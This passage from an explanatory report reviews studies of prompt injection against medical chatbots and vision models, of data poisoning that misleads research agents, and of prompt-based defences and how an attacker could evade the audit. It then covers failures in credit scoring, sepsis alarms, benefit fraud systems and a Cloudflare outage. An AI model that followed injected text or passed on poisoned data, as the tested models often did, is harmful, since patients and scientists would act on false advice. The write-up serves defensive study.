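The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 manipulated conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of the 108 unaltered ones. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave it in all of their manipulated conversations, and Claude gave it in 30 of 36. In 69.4% of the manipulated conversations, the models repeated the recommendation two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, though Claude did so much less often than the other two.

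One scenario tested whether models would recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend it in all three attempts, while the other two models recommended it in all six of theirs. Lee and colleagues then tried the scenario on larger models with a more refined attack that placed the hidden text in the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in five out of five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four out of five. None of them did so without the attack. The larger models are clearly not immune, but five attempts are too few to rank them, since a model that recommended the drug only 55% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing so in all five.

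In the test on larger models, the researchers simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that changed her message on its way to the model. An attacker with control of her browser could also change the answer on her screen, whatever the model wrote. The experiment is therefore more informative about attackers who control only part of what the model reads, such as a web page it looks up. But it did not test that route, and a model might be less influenced by a retrieved page than by a message from its user.

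The invented studies also mean that the experiment combines prompt injection with false evidence. A convincing forged guideline might mislead a doctor too, though very unlikely about the safety of thalidomide in pregnancy. Omar and colleagues' study of invented details showed that models often build on a false statement even when no instruction comes with it.

### Words hidden in medical pictures

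Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, studied models that read both images and text. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers: three each of CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of skin cancer, views from inside the digestive tract, and tissue under a microscope. They made 594 attacks that instructed the models to report that the organ looked healthy. They put the instruction in the text of the request, in the image itself, or in another image shown just before it. Some of the text in the images was very small or almost the same colour as the background, so a person would be unlikely to notice it.

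The table shows how often each model failed to report the cancer.

| Model | Without the hidden instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

All four models missed many cancers even without an attack, though the researchers had chosen images in which the disease was highly visible, so the models were already too unreliable for diagnosis. The large increase in missed cancers under attack still shows that a few words could outweigh the rest of the image. Low-contrast text worked about as well as clear text against GPT-4o and Reka Core but less well against the Claude models, possibly because they did not always read it.

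An attacker could add the writing before the image reaches the hospital. Patients often bring scans from outside clinics on a disc, and the hospital's security does not protect those files before they arrive. Adding writing takes almost no skill compared with forging a tumour. However, a person can find the writing by enlarging the image or raising its contrast, and it would not affect a radiologist or image software that cannot read text.

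Clusmann and colleagues added an instruction to behave ethically. This reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not significantly help the other models. They also gave a second copy of the model the same picture, including the writing, and had it check the first one's answer and look for malicious content. This check was not effective.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) extended this work to video in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. They tested four models with 100 clips from operations on eight tasks, such as finding a forgotten gauze sponge, recognising a polyp or judging a surgeon's skill. False text in the picture lowered the accuracy of all four models, and the drop was larger the longer the text stayed on the screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, fell from 80% to about 71% when the text appeared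 only early in the clip and to 50% when it was there throughout. Qwen 2.5-VL fell from 70% to 39% and 16% under the same two conditions.

In a more detailed test on bleeding, false text could make models miss bleeding or report it when there was none. When the text falsely reported bleeding, Qwen's accuracy on clips without any fell from 70% to 3%. False text that looked like ordinary information from the equipment misled the two Gemini models less than a conspicuous message did, but it misled GPT-o4-mini-high just as much. The test used only ten clips with bleeding and ten without, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

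Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before giving a verdict. The false text made these intermediate assessments less accurate too. A surgeon who read the model's reasoning to check its verdict might find an apparently coherent description of a wound that was not bleeding. This suggests that asking a model for its reasons is a weak check. It does not prove that the text changed how the model processed the image, because written reasoning may not accurately reflect how a model reached its answer.

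A message that wrongly reports bleeding is a false statement with no instruction in it, and it appears where true statements are often found, since operating-room screens are full of labels and readings. A model that ignored all text in the image would resist this attack but would also miss the patient's heart rate. It would need to detect that the text and the tissue disagree. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally flagged such an inconsistency.

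### Agents that fetch altered data sets

An agent chooses some of its own inputs, so an attacker can leave false data where an agent is likely to look. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested this with research agents. In the scenario, someone downloads a genuine data set, alters it to support a false conclusion and uploads it to a public repository. When an honest scientist later asks an agent to investigate the subject, the agent finds the false data and bases its report on them. The researchers call this indirect data poisoning, because nobody trains a model on the false data. The attacker never communicates with the agent or sees the scientist's request.

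The researchers chose five topics:

- discrimination in hiring
- immigration and birth rates in Europe
- police stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia
- accidents of self-driving cars and human drivers in California
- the effect of generative AI on people's motivation

For each topic, the researchers made one version of the data that contradicted the original finding and one that exaggerated it. The genuine hiring data ended in 2021, so they added invented studies from later years. For the motivation data, they changed the scores that participants had reported. For self-driving cars, they also invented a table of yearly mileage, which made two sets of accident records look comparable when they were not. Every altered data set came with a description written to support the false conclusion, but none contained hidden commands.

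One researcher altered the data while another wrote the requests without seeing the alterations. Each topic had three requests: a single neutral sentence, a version with some guidance on method, and a long one that asked for a critical analysis and pointed out possible pitfalls. None mentioned a particular data set. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, and Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three can search the internet and write and run programs. Each combination was repeated five times, for a total of 450 runs.

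The agents retrieved the altered data in 84.22% of runs. In 49.56%, the false data shaped the reported statistics or conclusion without a caveat or warning from the agent, which the researchers counted as a full success for the attacker. In another 9.78%, false results appeared with a caveat or a partial warning. The attack worked about equally well whether the data contradicted the original finding or exaggerated it.

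The agents flagged a problem in only 27 of 450 runs (6%). They attributed it to poor methods or reporting mistakes in 23 of those runs and recognised deliberate manipulation in the other four. Naming the wrong cause may not affect the answer if the agent rejects the data, but an agent that suspects only carelessness may correct one error and go on using the rest of the file.

Some agents made the false data look more trustworthy than the attacker had. One reported that the study behind an altered data set had been pre-registered (its plan was published in advance), although this was not in the description. Another wrote that a peer-reviewed article about the original data cited the altered version. Finding more evidence did not always correct the error, as some agents that had retrieved both versions repeated the attacker's criticism of the genuine one.

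### Why the agents' results differed

The attack succeeded fully in 62.0% of Gemini's runs, 55.3% of Claude's and 31.3% of Codex's. Codex also flagged problems most often, in 11.3% of its runs, against 4.7% for Claude and 2.0% for Gemini. These differences are too small to explain why the attack fully succeeded less often against Codex, so most of Codex's advantage came from leaving the data out or adding caveats, without identifying the data as suspicious.

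The wording of the request had a similar effect. With the one-sentence request, agents retrieved the altered data in 90.67% of runs and drew a false conclusion in 61.33%. With the critical request, the figures were 76.67% and 26.67%. The rate at which agents flagged a problem showed no reliable trend, at 3.33% for the one-sentence request, 8.67% for the middle one and 6.0% for the critical one. Gyevnár and colleagues conclude that the request changes which data an agent retrieves, but not whether it recognises tampering.

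The figures support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Each request had 150 runs. With the shortest request, 136 runs retrieved the data, and 92 of those, about two thirds, reached a false conclusion. If the critical request had affected only retrieval, about 78 of its 115 retrievals would have led to a false conclusion, but only 40 did. Most of the improvement therefore came after retrieval, when agents set the data aside for other reasons, such as a design that could not answer a question about causes. An attacker who knew this could write a description that made the data look suitable for such questions.

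When agents did not retrieve the altered data set, the reason was often their choice of search terms. Some searched for a single common word and got too many results, while others used so many words that the data set did not appear. This protection depends on luck, and an attacker could reduce it by choosing a better title, much as website owners choose words to rank higher in search engines.

The rate of full success also varied by topic, from 35.6% for self-driving cars to 68.9% for motivation. The researchers suggest that some requests encouraged more scepticism, and that models have weaker expectations about new questions such as the effect of AI on motivation. The false entries in the altered hiring and police data also covered years missing from the original files, so an agent that compared the two versions would have found no direct contradiction for those years.

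All five topics are social questions on which experts often disagree, and all the data were in tables, so the percentages should not be applied to science in general. False data might be less convincing in a field with well-established results, though they might also be harder for a non-specialist to spot.

For ethical reasons, the researchers did not publish the altered data. They kept the data in private repositories on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework. They gave the agents a search tool that returned private and public data sets together, all labelled as public, and told them to use it before searching the wider internet. This instruction may have raised the retrieval rate, since agents might otherwise have started with published articles. In a few runs without the instruction, agents still looked for data sets. The activity logs contained no sign that any agent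 had noticed the deception.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the runs. One researcher independently graded a random tenth of them and largely agreed with its grades, so the grading is probably sound overall. But a few wrong grades could noticeably change a figure as small as the 6% for flagged runs.

### An audit before use

Gyevnár and colleagues then ran a second set of 450 experiments to test two remedies, both only instructions to the agent. The first told the agent to act as an honest, critical scientist with high statistical standards. The second added an audit of each data set's provenance. The agent had to look for credible publications that used the data, check signs of use such as downloads, search for statistical anomalies, compare the data with related data sets, and consider whether someone had manipulated the data. It then combined the five results into a risk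 rating. All runs used the one-sentence requests, which had been the most vulnerable.

| Share of 150 runs in which | No remedy | Scientist instruction | Scientist instruction and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent used the altered data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| false results appeared, with or without a caveat | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| the agent flagged a problem | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

The attacker's full success rate fell to 16.67% with the scientist instruction and to zero with the audit. Agents still used the altered data in 60 of the 150 audited runs, but false results appeared in only 13, each time with a caveat or a partial warning. In the others, the agent used the data in part of the analysis without affecting the reported results, or recognised the manipulation. A scientist who read only the main conclusion of one of the 13 reports could still be misled.

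Zero in 150 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. A more serious uncertainty is that the attacker in the experiment did not try to defeat the audit. The agents' risk ratings depended most on whether the data agreed with related data sets and on simple anomalies, such as impossible values or numbers spread too evenly. An attacker who knew this could generate more realistic numbers, upload a second false data set that agreed with the first, and inflate the download count, which the researchers say is easy on most of the platforms. They acknowledge that other defences might be needed against more advanced attackers.

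Using several agents improved detection because they tended to miss different cases. When the researchers treated a data set as suspicious if any of the three agents flagged it, detection with the audit rose by 18.67 percentage points. This rule also combines the false alarms of all three agents.

The audit advised against genuine data sets in three cases, a false alarm rate of 2% according to the researchers. The warnings had some basis, since those data contained real anomalies. But if one data set in a thousand were tampered with and the same rate applied to each genuine one, a scientist would get about 20 false alarms for every altered data set in the repository, and might soon stop reading the warnings.

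## Measurements of systems in use

In a working system, unlike in an experiment, somebody has to find the errors before anyone can measure them. This requires a second source of information, such as a customer's knowledge of her debts or a doctor's diagnosis. Each study below covers only the errors that its second source can reveal.

### Mistakes in credit reports

Three national agencies keep credit files on about 200 million Americans. Roughly 30,000 lenders, debt collectors, public offices and others send them records, which the agencies must match to the right person. Social Security numbers are often missing or mistyped, so an agency will accept a record with a different number if the other details match well enough. One person's debt can therefore end up in another person's file.

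The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, measured the accuracy of these files in 2012 and followed up a year later. According to the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015), 1,001 randomly selected consumers checked their reports from all three agencies for errors with an assistant's help. The researchers encouraged them to use the ordinary legal procedure to dispute any error that might affect their credit score. The researchers then obtained new reports and compared them with the old ones.

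| Result | Consumers | Share of all 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one possible error that could matter | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a change in their credit score | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 52 | 5% |

The last row is the closest to a decision, because a better tier might have brought a lower interest rate on a car loan. Most of the other corrections made little difference. For more than half of the 129 people whose score changed, the largest change was under 20 points. But if 5% of all 200 million people had errors that kept them out of a better tier, that would still be 10 million people.

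These figures cover only errors that a consumer noticed and an agency agreed to change. A consumer has no reason to dispute an error in her favour, such as a missing default, so the study provides little evidence of what such errors cost lenders. It may also have missed errors that the agencies refused to correct. A year later, the researchers interviewed 121 people who had at least one unresolved dispute. Of these, 37 accepted that the original entry was right, and 84 still believed that something in their file was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to drop the dispute, most often because the error no longer seemed important.

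Corrections usually lasted. The researchers obtained new reports for 202 of the 206 people whose files had changed, and a deleted negative entry had come back in only two cases. These findings describe credit files from more than a decade ago, and the agencies have changed some of their practices since.

### Credit files with too little in them

A credit file with no errors can still contain little information that is useful to a lender. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) examined how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default for different groups of US mortgage applicants. The measure was AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The score's AUC was about 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and about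 9% lower for low-income applicants.

Blattner and Nelson had credit reports on 50 million people, so they could also include rejected mortgage applicants by checking whether those applicants defaulted on other loans, such as car loans. This is a reasonable substitute for mortgage defaults because the two were closely correlated among people who did get a mortgage.

The gap could have come from the scoring model, which is not allowed to use race and might therefore fit minority borrowers badly. To test this, Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group and gave disadvantaged groups more weight in training. Neither step narrowed the gap much, even with hundreds of features and more advanced methods. Differences in applicants' credit files, such as few loans, a short history, only one kind of account or past defaults, explained about half of the gap. The rest was mostly among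 people with no recorded default. Blattner and Nelson attributed this to differences in how lenders report defaults and in how predictable default is.

Noise in a score can cost good borrowers a loan even when the lender handles it correctly. Suppose two groups of applicants have the same average creditworthiness and the same spread of 1 unit around it. The score's random error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in group A and 1.1 in group B. One applicant from each group scores 2 units above the average. The lender should discount each score according to its noise:

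best estimate = score × 1 / (1 + noise²)

This gives 1.6 for the applicant from group A and 0.9 for the applicant from group B. If the lender requires 1.2, it approves only the first. (If it required less than the average, the same discount would help weak applicants from group B.)

The ratio in this example, 2.2, is Blattner and Nelson's estimate for minority applicants compared with others. They put it into a model of the mortgage market and calculated that equally precise scores would cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, including that distributions are bell-shaped and that lenders choose only whom to approve, not what interest to charge. The difference in precision is better established, because they found it by two methods.

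The dispute procedure cannot fix a thin file, because the file contains no wrong entry. People who are refused credit also don't build up the history that would make their next score more precise, so the problem can persist.

### The sepsis alarm at Michigan Medicine

In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for hospital records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Like the loan score, the model was a form of logistic regression. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

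*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes. The researchers determined afterwards which patients had sepsis, using official surveillance criteria and a combination of diagnosis codes and clinical signs. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

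The researchers also counted alerts at a score of 6 or higher, a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The counts they published give this picture:

| Hospital stays | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| Without sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
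| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Many of the patients it identified were already receiving antibiotics in time. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis whose treatment was late, or one for every 38 alerts. With a higher alert threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alerts but missed more cases.

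### Incomplete records or a faulty model

In *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, a commentary on AI governance, Santoro (2026) blames the hospital's records for these results. He writes that laboratory values, vital signs and chart updates arrived late or in fields the model could not read, and that a doctor using the same records would have had the same compromised information.

The study's abstract reports no finding about missing or late records. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's researchers, instead blamed the way Epic had developed the model. Epic had taken its training labels from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that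 doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh considered Epic's definition of sepsis too imprecise to be useful to doctors, though he did not call the company's own analysis wrong.

The model also used antibiotics as a feature, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. An alert was of little use by then, but Epic's measure of accuracy could still count it as a success. The Michigan researchers excluded scores from after the doctor had acted.

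On this account, the faulty data were the training labels, not the live inputs. A hospital therefore could not fix the problem by improving its own record-keeping, because only Epic could relabel its training data.

None of this proves that Michigan's records were complete. The hospital could check by rerunning the old model on corrected charts, with every late result entered at the time it should have been available. If the model then caught far more cases, problems with the live inputs had caused it to miss them. Comparing patients with complete and incomplete charts would be easier but less reliable, since doctors order more tests for sicker patients.

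Another approach is to run a different model on the same records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Epic's model on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, including Michigan. The study tested the second version, released in 2022, while the first ran silently in the background. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the second's from 0.82 to 0.92, and the second scored higher at every site. The records therefore held enough information for much better predictions than the first version made.

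That counts against Santoro's explanation but doesn't rule it out, because each hospital had adjusted the new model to its own past patients, the new model may depend on different fields, and records from 2024 may be more complete than those from 2019. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to tell apart from their other symptoms.

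### The newer sepsis model

The results for the second version differed a good deal between the four health systems:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of the sepsis cases tested | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

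A hospital could easily misconfigure the model by copying another hospital's threshold. Michigan misses 40% of cases at a threshold of 14, and it would miss more at Emory's threshold of 37, even if the software and records worked as intended.

The last row shows a problem with missing inputs. The new model is unreliable during a patient's first hour unless the laboratory has returned a complete blood count, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and ignored those scores. This meant excluding patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases there therefore gives a reliable warning in only about 42% of all cases. The evidence supports Santoro's concern about incomplete records more for this version than for the old one.

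The alerts may also have influenced the measurement. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, so a false alarm could be counted as a correct alert. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals introduced the new model, so this effect was probably small.

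According to Epic's figures, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had the new one.

### Too many people just below the line

People who change their data on purpose don't report it, but if enough of them respond to the same rule, the change shows in the statistics. Suppose a government gives a benefit to every household with a poverty score below 50. Before anyone knows the formula, about 2,000 households score 48 or 49, and about 2,000 score 50 or 51. After the formula leaks, the numbers are 2,800 and 1,200. People's real circumstances would not explain such a jump exactly at the cutoff. About 800 households have probably moved below it, though the figures can't be used to tell which ones.

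Camacho and Conover (2011) found that poverty scores in Colombia piled up just below the eligibility line for social programmes once local officials knew the formula, a pattern economists call bunching. The timing is important evidence of manipulation, because a pile-up that had always been there might come from rounding or from the way interviewers filled in the forms. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) report in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* that the manipulation corresponded to 7% of the country's health and social security budget. They also quote anecdotes of people hiding their possessions, or borrowing and lending children to change the size of a household.

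Bunching does not show how the scores changed. The same pile-up could occur if officials tampered with the record by lowering numbers on forms, if families gave honest interviewers false information by hiding their televisions, or if families sold their televisions and told the truth.

A comparison between groups can detect smaller changes. In an Indonesian study that Björkegren and colleagues cite, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey. The researchers could attribute this to the question because they compared people who had been asked it with people who had not.

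### Diagnoses in private Medicare plans

In traditional Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, the government mostly pays for treatments. For someone in a private Medicare plan, it pays the plan a fixed sum, which is higher if the person has more diagnoses on record or more severe ones. Private plans therefore have a financial reason to record every illness, which doctors in traditional Medicare often lack.

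Private plans may attract healthier or sicker people, so comparing average diagnoses in the two systems would not show whether private plans code more intensively. Geruso and Layton instead looked at the average recorded risk of everyone on Medicare in a local area. If both systems record the same risk for the same person, that average should stay the same when people move between them and nothing else changes. If private plans record 10% more, the average rises by about 1% when the private share rises from 20% to 30%, whoever moved. Geruso and Layton found that the same people did get higher risk scores in private plans.

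More intensive coding can be accurate. For example, a plan may send a nurse to a member's home, and she may find diabetes that the member's doctor treated but never recorded as a diagnosis. Adding it makes the record more accurate. A plan could also invent the diabetes, which would be tampering. Mild or past conditions on which honest doctors might disagree fall between these two cases. All three kinds of coding raise the risk score, and the statistical comparison adds them together. An auditor can separate them only by checking patients' medical records for tests, symptoms and treatment that support the diagnosis.

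The government can overpay private plans even if every diagnosis is correct. If it sets the payment for a condition using data from traditional Medicare, where doctors mainly record the serious cases, the amount will be too high for the mild cases that private plans also record. UNIDIR warns of the same mismatch between development data and deployment data in weapons.

### A scoring rule that expects manipulation

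A lender has to know how easily people can change each feature to apply the theory of strategic classification. Björkegren and colleagues measured this in Kenya, where 27% of adults had a loan from a phone app at the time. These apps calculate credit scores from how people use their phones.

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they built an app that paid cash. It recorded the phone use of 1,557 volunteers, but not the content of their calls and messages. In some weeks it offered each person a random amount for changing one behaviour, for example 3 shillings for every text sent. The responses showed that texts were easier to change than calls, and that outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones, which depend on somebody else. The most adept tenth of participants found manipulation at least 2.5 times easier than the least adept tenth.

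In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use looked like that of, for example, a high earner. In the earlier data, high earners had made more calls and sent fewer texts, so an ordinary learning method gave each outgoing text a weight of −0.395. The researchers assumed that people change a behaviour by its weight divided by a measure of how hard it is to change, which for texts was 0.035. By this formula, the average person would send about 11 fewer texts a week to look richer. Their manipulation-proof method accounted for this by reducing the weight to −0.107, which lowered the expected change to about three texts. It barely changed the weight on outgoing calls, which are hard to manipulate.

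Björkegren and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of the two rules and either kept the rule secret or showed them the exact weights with a calculator. The table shows the typical error in the weekly payments, combining the results for income, intelligence and overall phone activity.

| | Ordinary rule | Manipulation-proof rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule kept secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Rule shown to participants | $4.93 | $4.31 |

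Publishing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. The manipulation-proof rule, when published, had an error 8% higher than that of the ordinary rule when kept secret. A lender that has to explain its decisions would therefore lose less accuracy by using the manipulation-proof rule than by publishing the ordinary one.

The advantage is less certain than these percentages imply. Each published rule is based on fewer than 260 weekly observations, and the measured changes in calls and texts varied so much that chance could explain them. For income alone, the errors were $3.87 and $3.66. Phone use predicted income poorly from the start, explaining only about 2% of the differences between people, and the typical error was larger than the average payment of about $3. A real lender would have better predictors, but its customers would also have more money at stake and months to learn the rule.

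Few lenders could run such an experiment. As a cheaper alternative, the researchers asked 177 people, including academics and research staff, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The respondents underestimated the costs of manipulation, but their estimates correlated with the measured costs at 0.75. A bank could ask its own loan officers which fields applicants find easiest to change.

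### Hidden text in job applications

Some job applicants use white or tiny text to hide instructions in their CVs for the language model that does the screening. The evidence is in each file, so researchers can measure this without looking for a cluster of cases at a threshold. A program can extract all the text from each CV, compare it with what a person sees on the page and count the files in which the two differ.

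A count of CVs with hidden text can be too high or too low as a measure of prompt injection. It includes CVs with leftover template text and CVs in which the applicant hid keywords for older software that only matches words. It misses instructions written in plain sight. It also counts attempts whether or not they work. An employer would have to submit the same CV with and without the hidden line to learn whether the line improves an applicant's ranking.

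### Why a single attack is harder to see

The methods for finding bunching and intensive coding work because many people respond to the same incentive in the same direction. In the poverty example, the size of a group of 2,000 households varies by about 45 through chance alone. An excess of 800 is easy to detect, but 20 forged scores would be indistinguishable from chance variation. A careful forger would also avoid the line and choose a score of 43, where nobody expects an excess.

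Researchers often know when mass gaming began, such as the month in which officials learned the formula, so they can compare the figures before and after. They don't know when a covert attacker acted, and the attacker may have changed only one record. A backdoor planted in a bank's training data leaves the distribution of scores almost unchanged until the attacker uses it.

Narrower comparisons help somewhat. If one clinic invents diagnoses, the national average hardly moves, but an analyst who compares clinics of similar size with similar patients may notice that this one reports twice as much heart failure as the others. If the clinic invented diagnoses for only three patients, she would need to look at their charts.

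## Investigations of wrong data and misconfigured systems

To find out how one wrong decision came about, someone has to trace the data through the settings, logs and original records, because statistics on thousands of decisions seldom explain it. Courts and regulators have done this for a few systems. Companies sometimes publish a post-mortem, an engineers' report on a failure, but they choose what to leave out.

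### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began processing claims with a rule-based system called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). It compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. Until August 2015, it could issue a fraud finding against a claimant without any employee looking at the case.

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the procedure in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a lawsuit brought by former claimants whose allegations the court had to accept as true at that stage. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that she had no reason to open once her benefits had ended. If she did not answer within ten days, or if her answer was unsatisfactory under the system's rules, MiDAS recorded fraud.

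Some discrepancies arose because MiDAS spread income evenly over a quarter. Suppose a woman earns 1,300 dollars a week for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other eight weeks and correctly reports no earnings. Her employer correctly reports 6,500 dollars for the quarter. MiDAS spreads this over all 13 weeks, at 500 dollars a week, so she appears to have hidden 500 dollars in each of the eight weeks. As in Australia's Robodebt scheme, the discrepancy comes from a faulty rule for comparing two accurate records.

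Claimants had to repay the benefits along with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the agency could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. A later state review of more than 22,000 automated findings concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. Anyone who had checked 50 of these findings against weekly payslips would have expected about 46 to be wrong. The problem lasted 22 months, but even an audit this small could have exposed it in the first month.

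According to the agency's 2017 figures, about 85% of the findings that MiDAS made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of those with some human involvement. The difference may partly reflect which cases reached staff, but an employee's involvement did not make a finding reliable. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for the violation of their right to due process, and the state later agreed to pay $20 million.

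### A heart-risk score with the wrong codes

QRISK2 is a statistical score that estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. It combines factors such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and other illnesses. Since 2014, English guidelines have advised family doctors (GPs) to offer statins, which lower cholesterol, to patients with a risk of 10% or more.

In May 2016, the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, announced that the QRISK2 calculator in SystmOne, GP software made by TPP, had given wrong results. Practices had used the calculator since 2009. The published formula was sound, but the software incorrectly mapped the codes in patients' records to the features in the formula, so the calculator overstated the risk of some patients and understated that of others.

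Suppose, for example, that the mapping leaves out one of several codes for a former smoker. A doctor has recorded a patient's smoking history correctly, but the calculator treats him as someone who never smoked and shows a risk of 9% instead of 11%, so the doctor does not offer him a statin. Another patient with the same missing code has a true risk of 25%, and her doctor still offers her a statin when the calculator shows 21%.

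According to press reports, hundreds of thousands of patients might be affected, while the regulator considered the risk to patients low. Both may be right if most of the wrong percentages were still on the correct side of the threshold.

Doctors had little chance of noticing the fault during a consultation, because 9% is a plausible risk. Later events would not have revealed it either, because a patient with a score of 9% who had a heart attack could have been one of the nine in a hundred expected to have one. The surest test would have been to type the values from patients' charts into a separate QRISK2 calculator and compare the results. This would have exposed the fault as long as at least one of the patients had the missing code.

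### Cloudflare's bot detector

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. Its bot detector uses a trained model to score each request, so website owners can block automated visitors. The model needs a file that lists its features, which Cloudflare regenerates every five minutes to keep up with new kinds of bots.

On 18 November 2025, a feature file brought down much of Cloudflare's network. According to the post-mortem Cloudflare (2025) published the same day, engineers had changed the permissions on a database so that users could see the details of some underlying tables they already had access to. The program that generated the file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database. Before the change, this query returned each column once. Afterwards, it also returned the columns of the underlying tables, so the file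 contained many duplicate features.

The proxy, the software that routes the traffic, set aside memory for at most 200 features. The model normally used about 60, so the limit had seemed generous. The new file exceeded it. (The post-mortem also describes the file as having doubled in size, which does not quite fit, since twice 60 is only 120.)

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
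| 11:28 | First errors on customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers move two internal services to an older version of the proxy |
| 13:37 | The team is confident that the feature file is the trigger and works on restoring an old one |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the creation of new files |
| 14:30 | A correct file is in place and most traffic flows again |
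| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Cloudflare detected the failure within three minutes but needed about two hours to find the cause. The program generated a new file every five minutes, and the file could be good or bad because the permission change had at first reached only part of the database cluster. The network recovered and failed again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, coincidentally went down at the same time. The engineers suspected a flood of malicious traffic, but nobody had tampered with anything.

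Cloudflare was then moving its customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one. The new version stopped with an error, and visitors saw an error page. The old version showed no error but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers on it whose rules blocked bots turned away many real people. Customers on the old version who did not use the score in their rules saw no effect.

A shop on the old proxy that blocks every request with a score below 30 would now block all its customers, because they all score zero. The rule does not distinguish a zero that means "almost certainly a bot" from one that means "no score available". In the experiments on missing data, a placeholder of −1 in an empty income field caused the same kind of confusion.

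The silent failure was less harmful in some respects. At 13:05, the engineers deliberately moved two internal services to the older version because the fault did less damage there. A website that ignored bot scores was much better off with a meaningless zero than with an error page. A bank might prefer its credit software to stop, because staff would notice within minutes and could process applications by hand. If the software instead gave everyone a score of zero, the bank would refuse every applicant, or approve every applicant if zero meant low risk, until somebody questioned the scores.

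The post-mortem includes no count of the visitors whom the old version wrongly blocked, so this silent failure is much less well documented than the visible one. Cloudflare's listed remedies include checking its own configuration files as strictly as files from users. Comparing the new file with the previous one would have shown the jump in features before the new file reached the network.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

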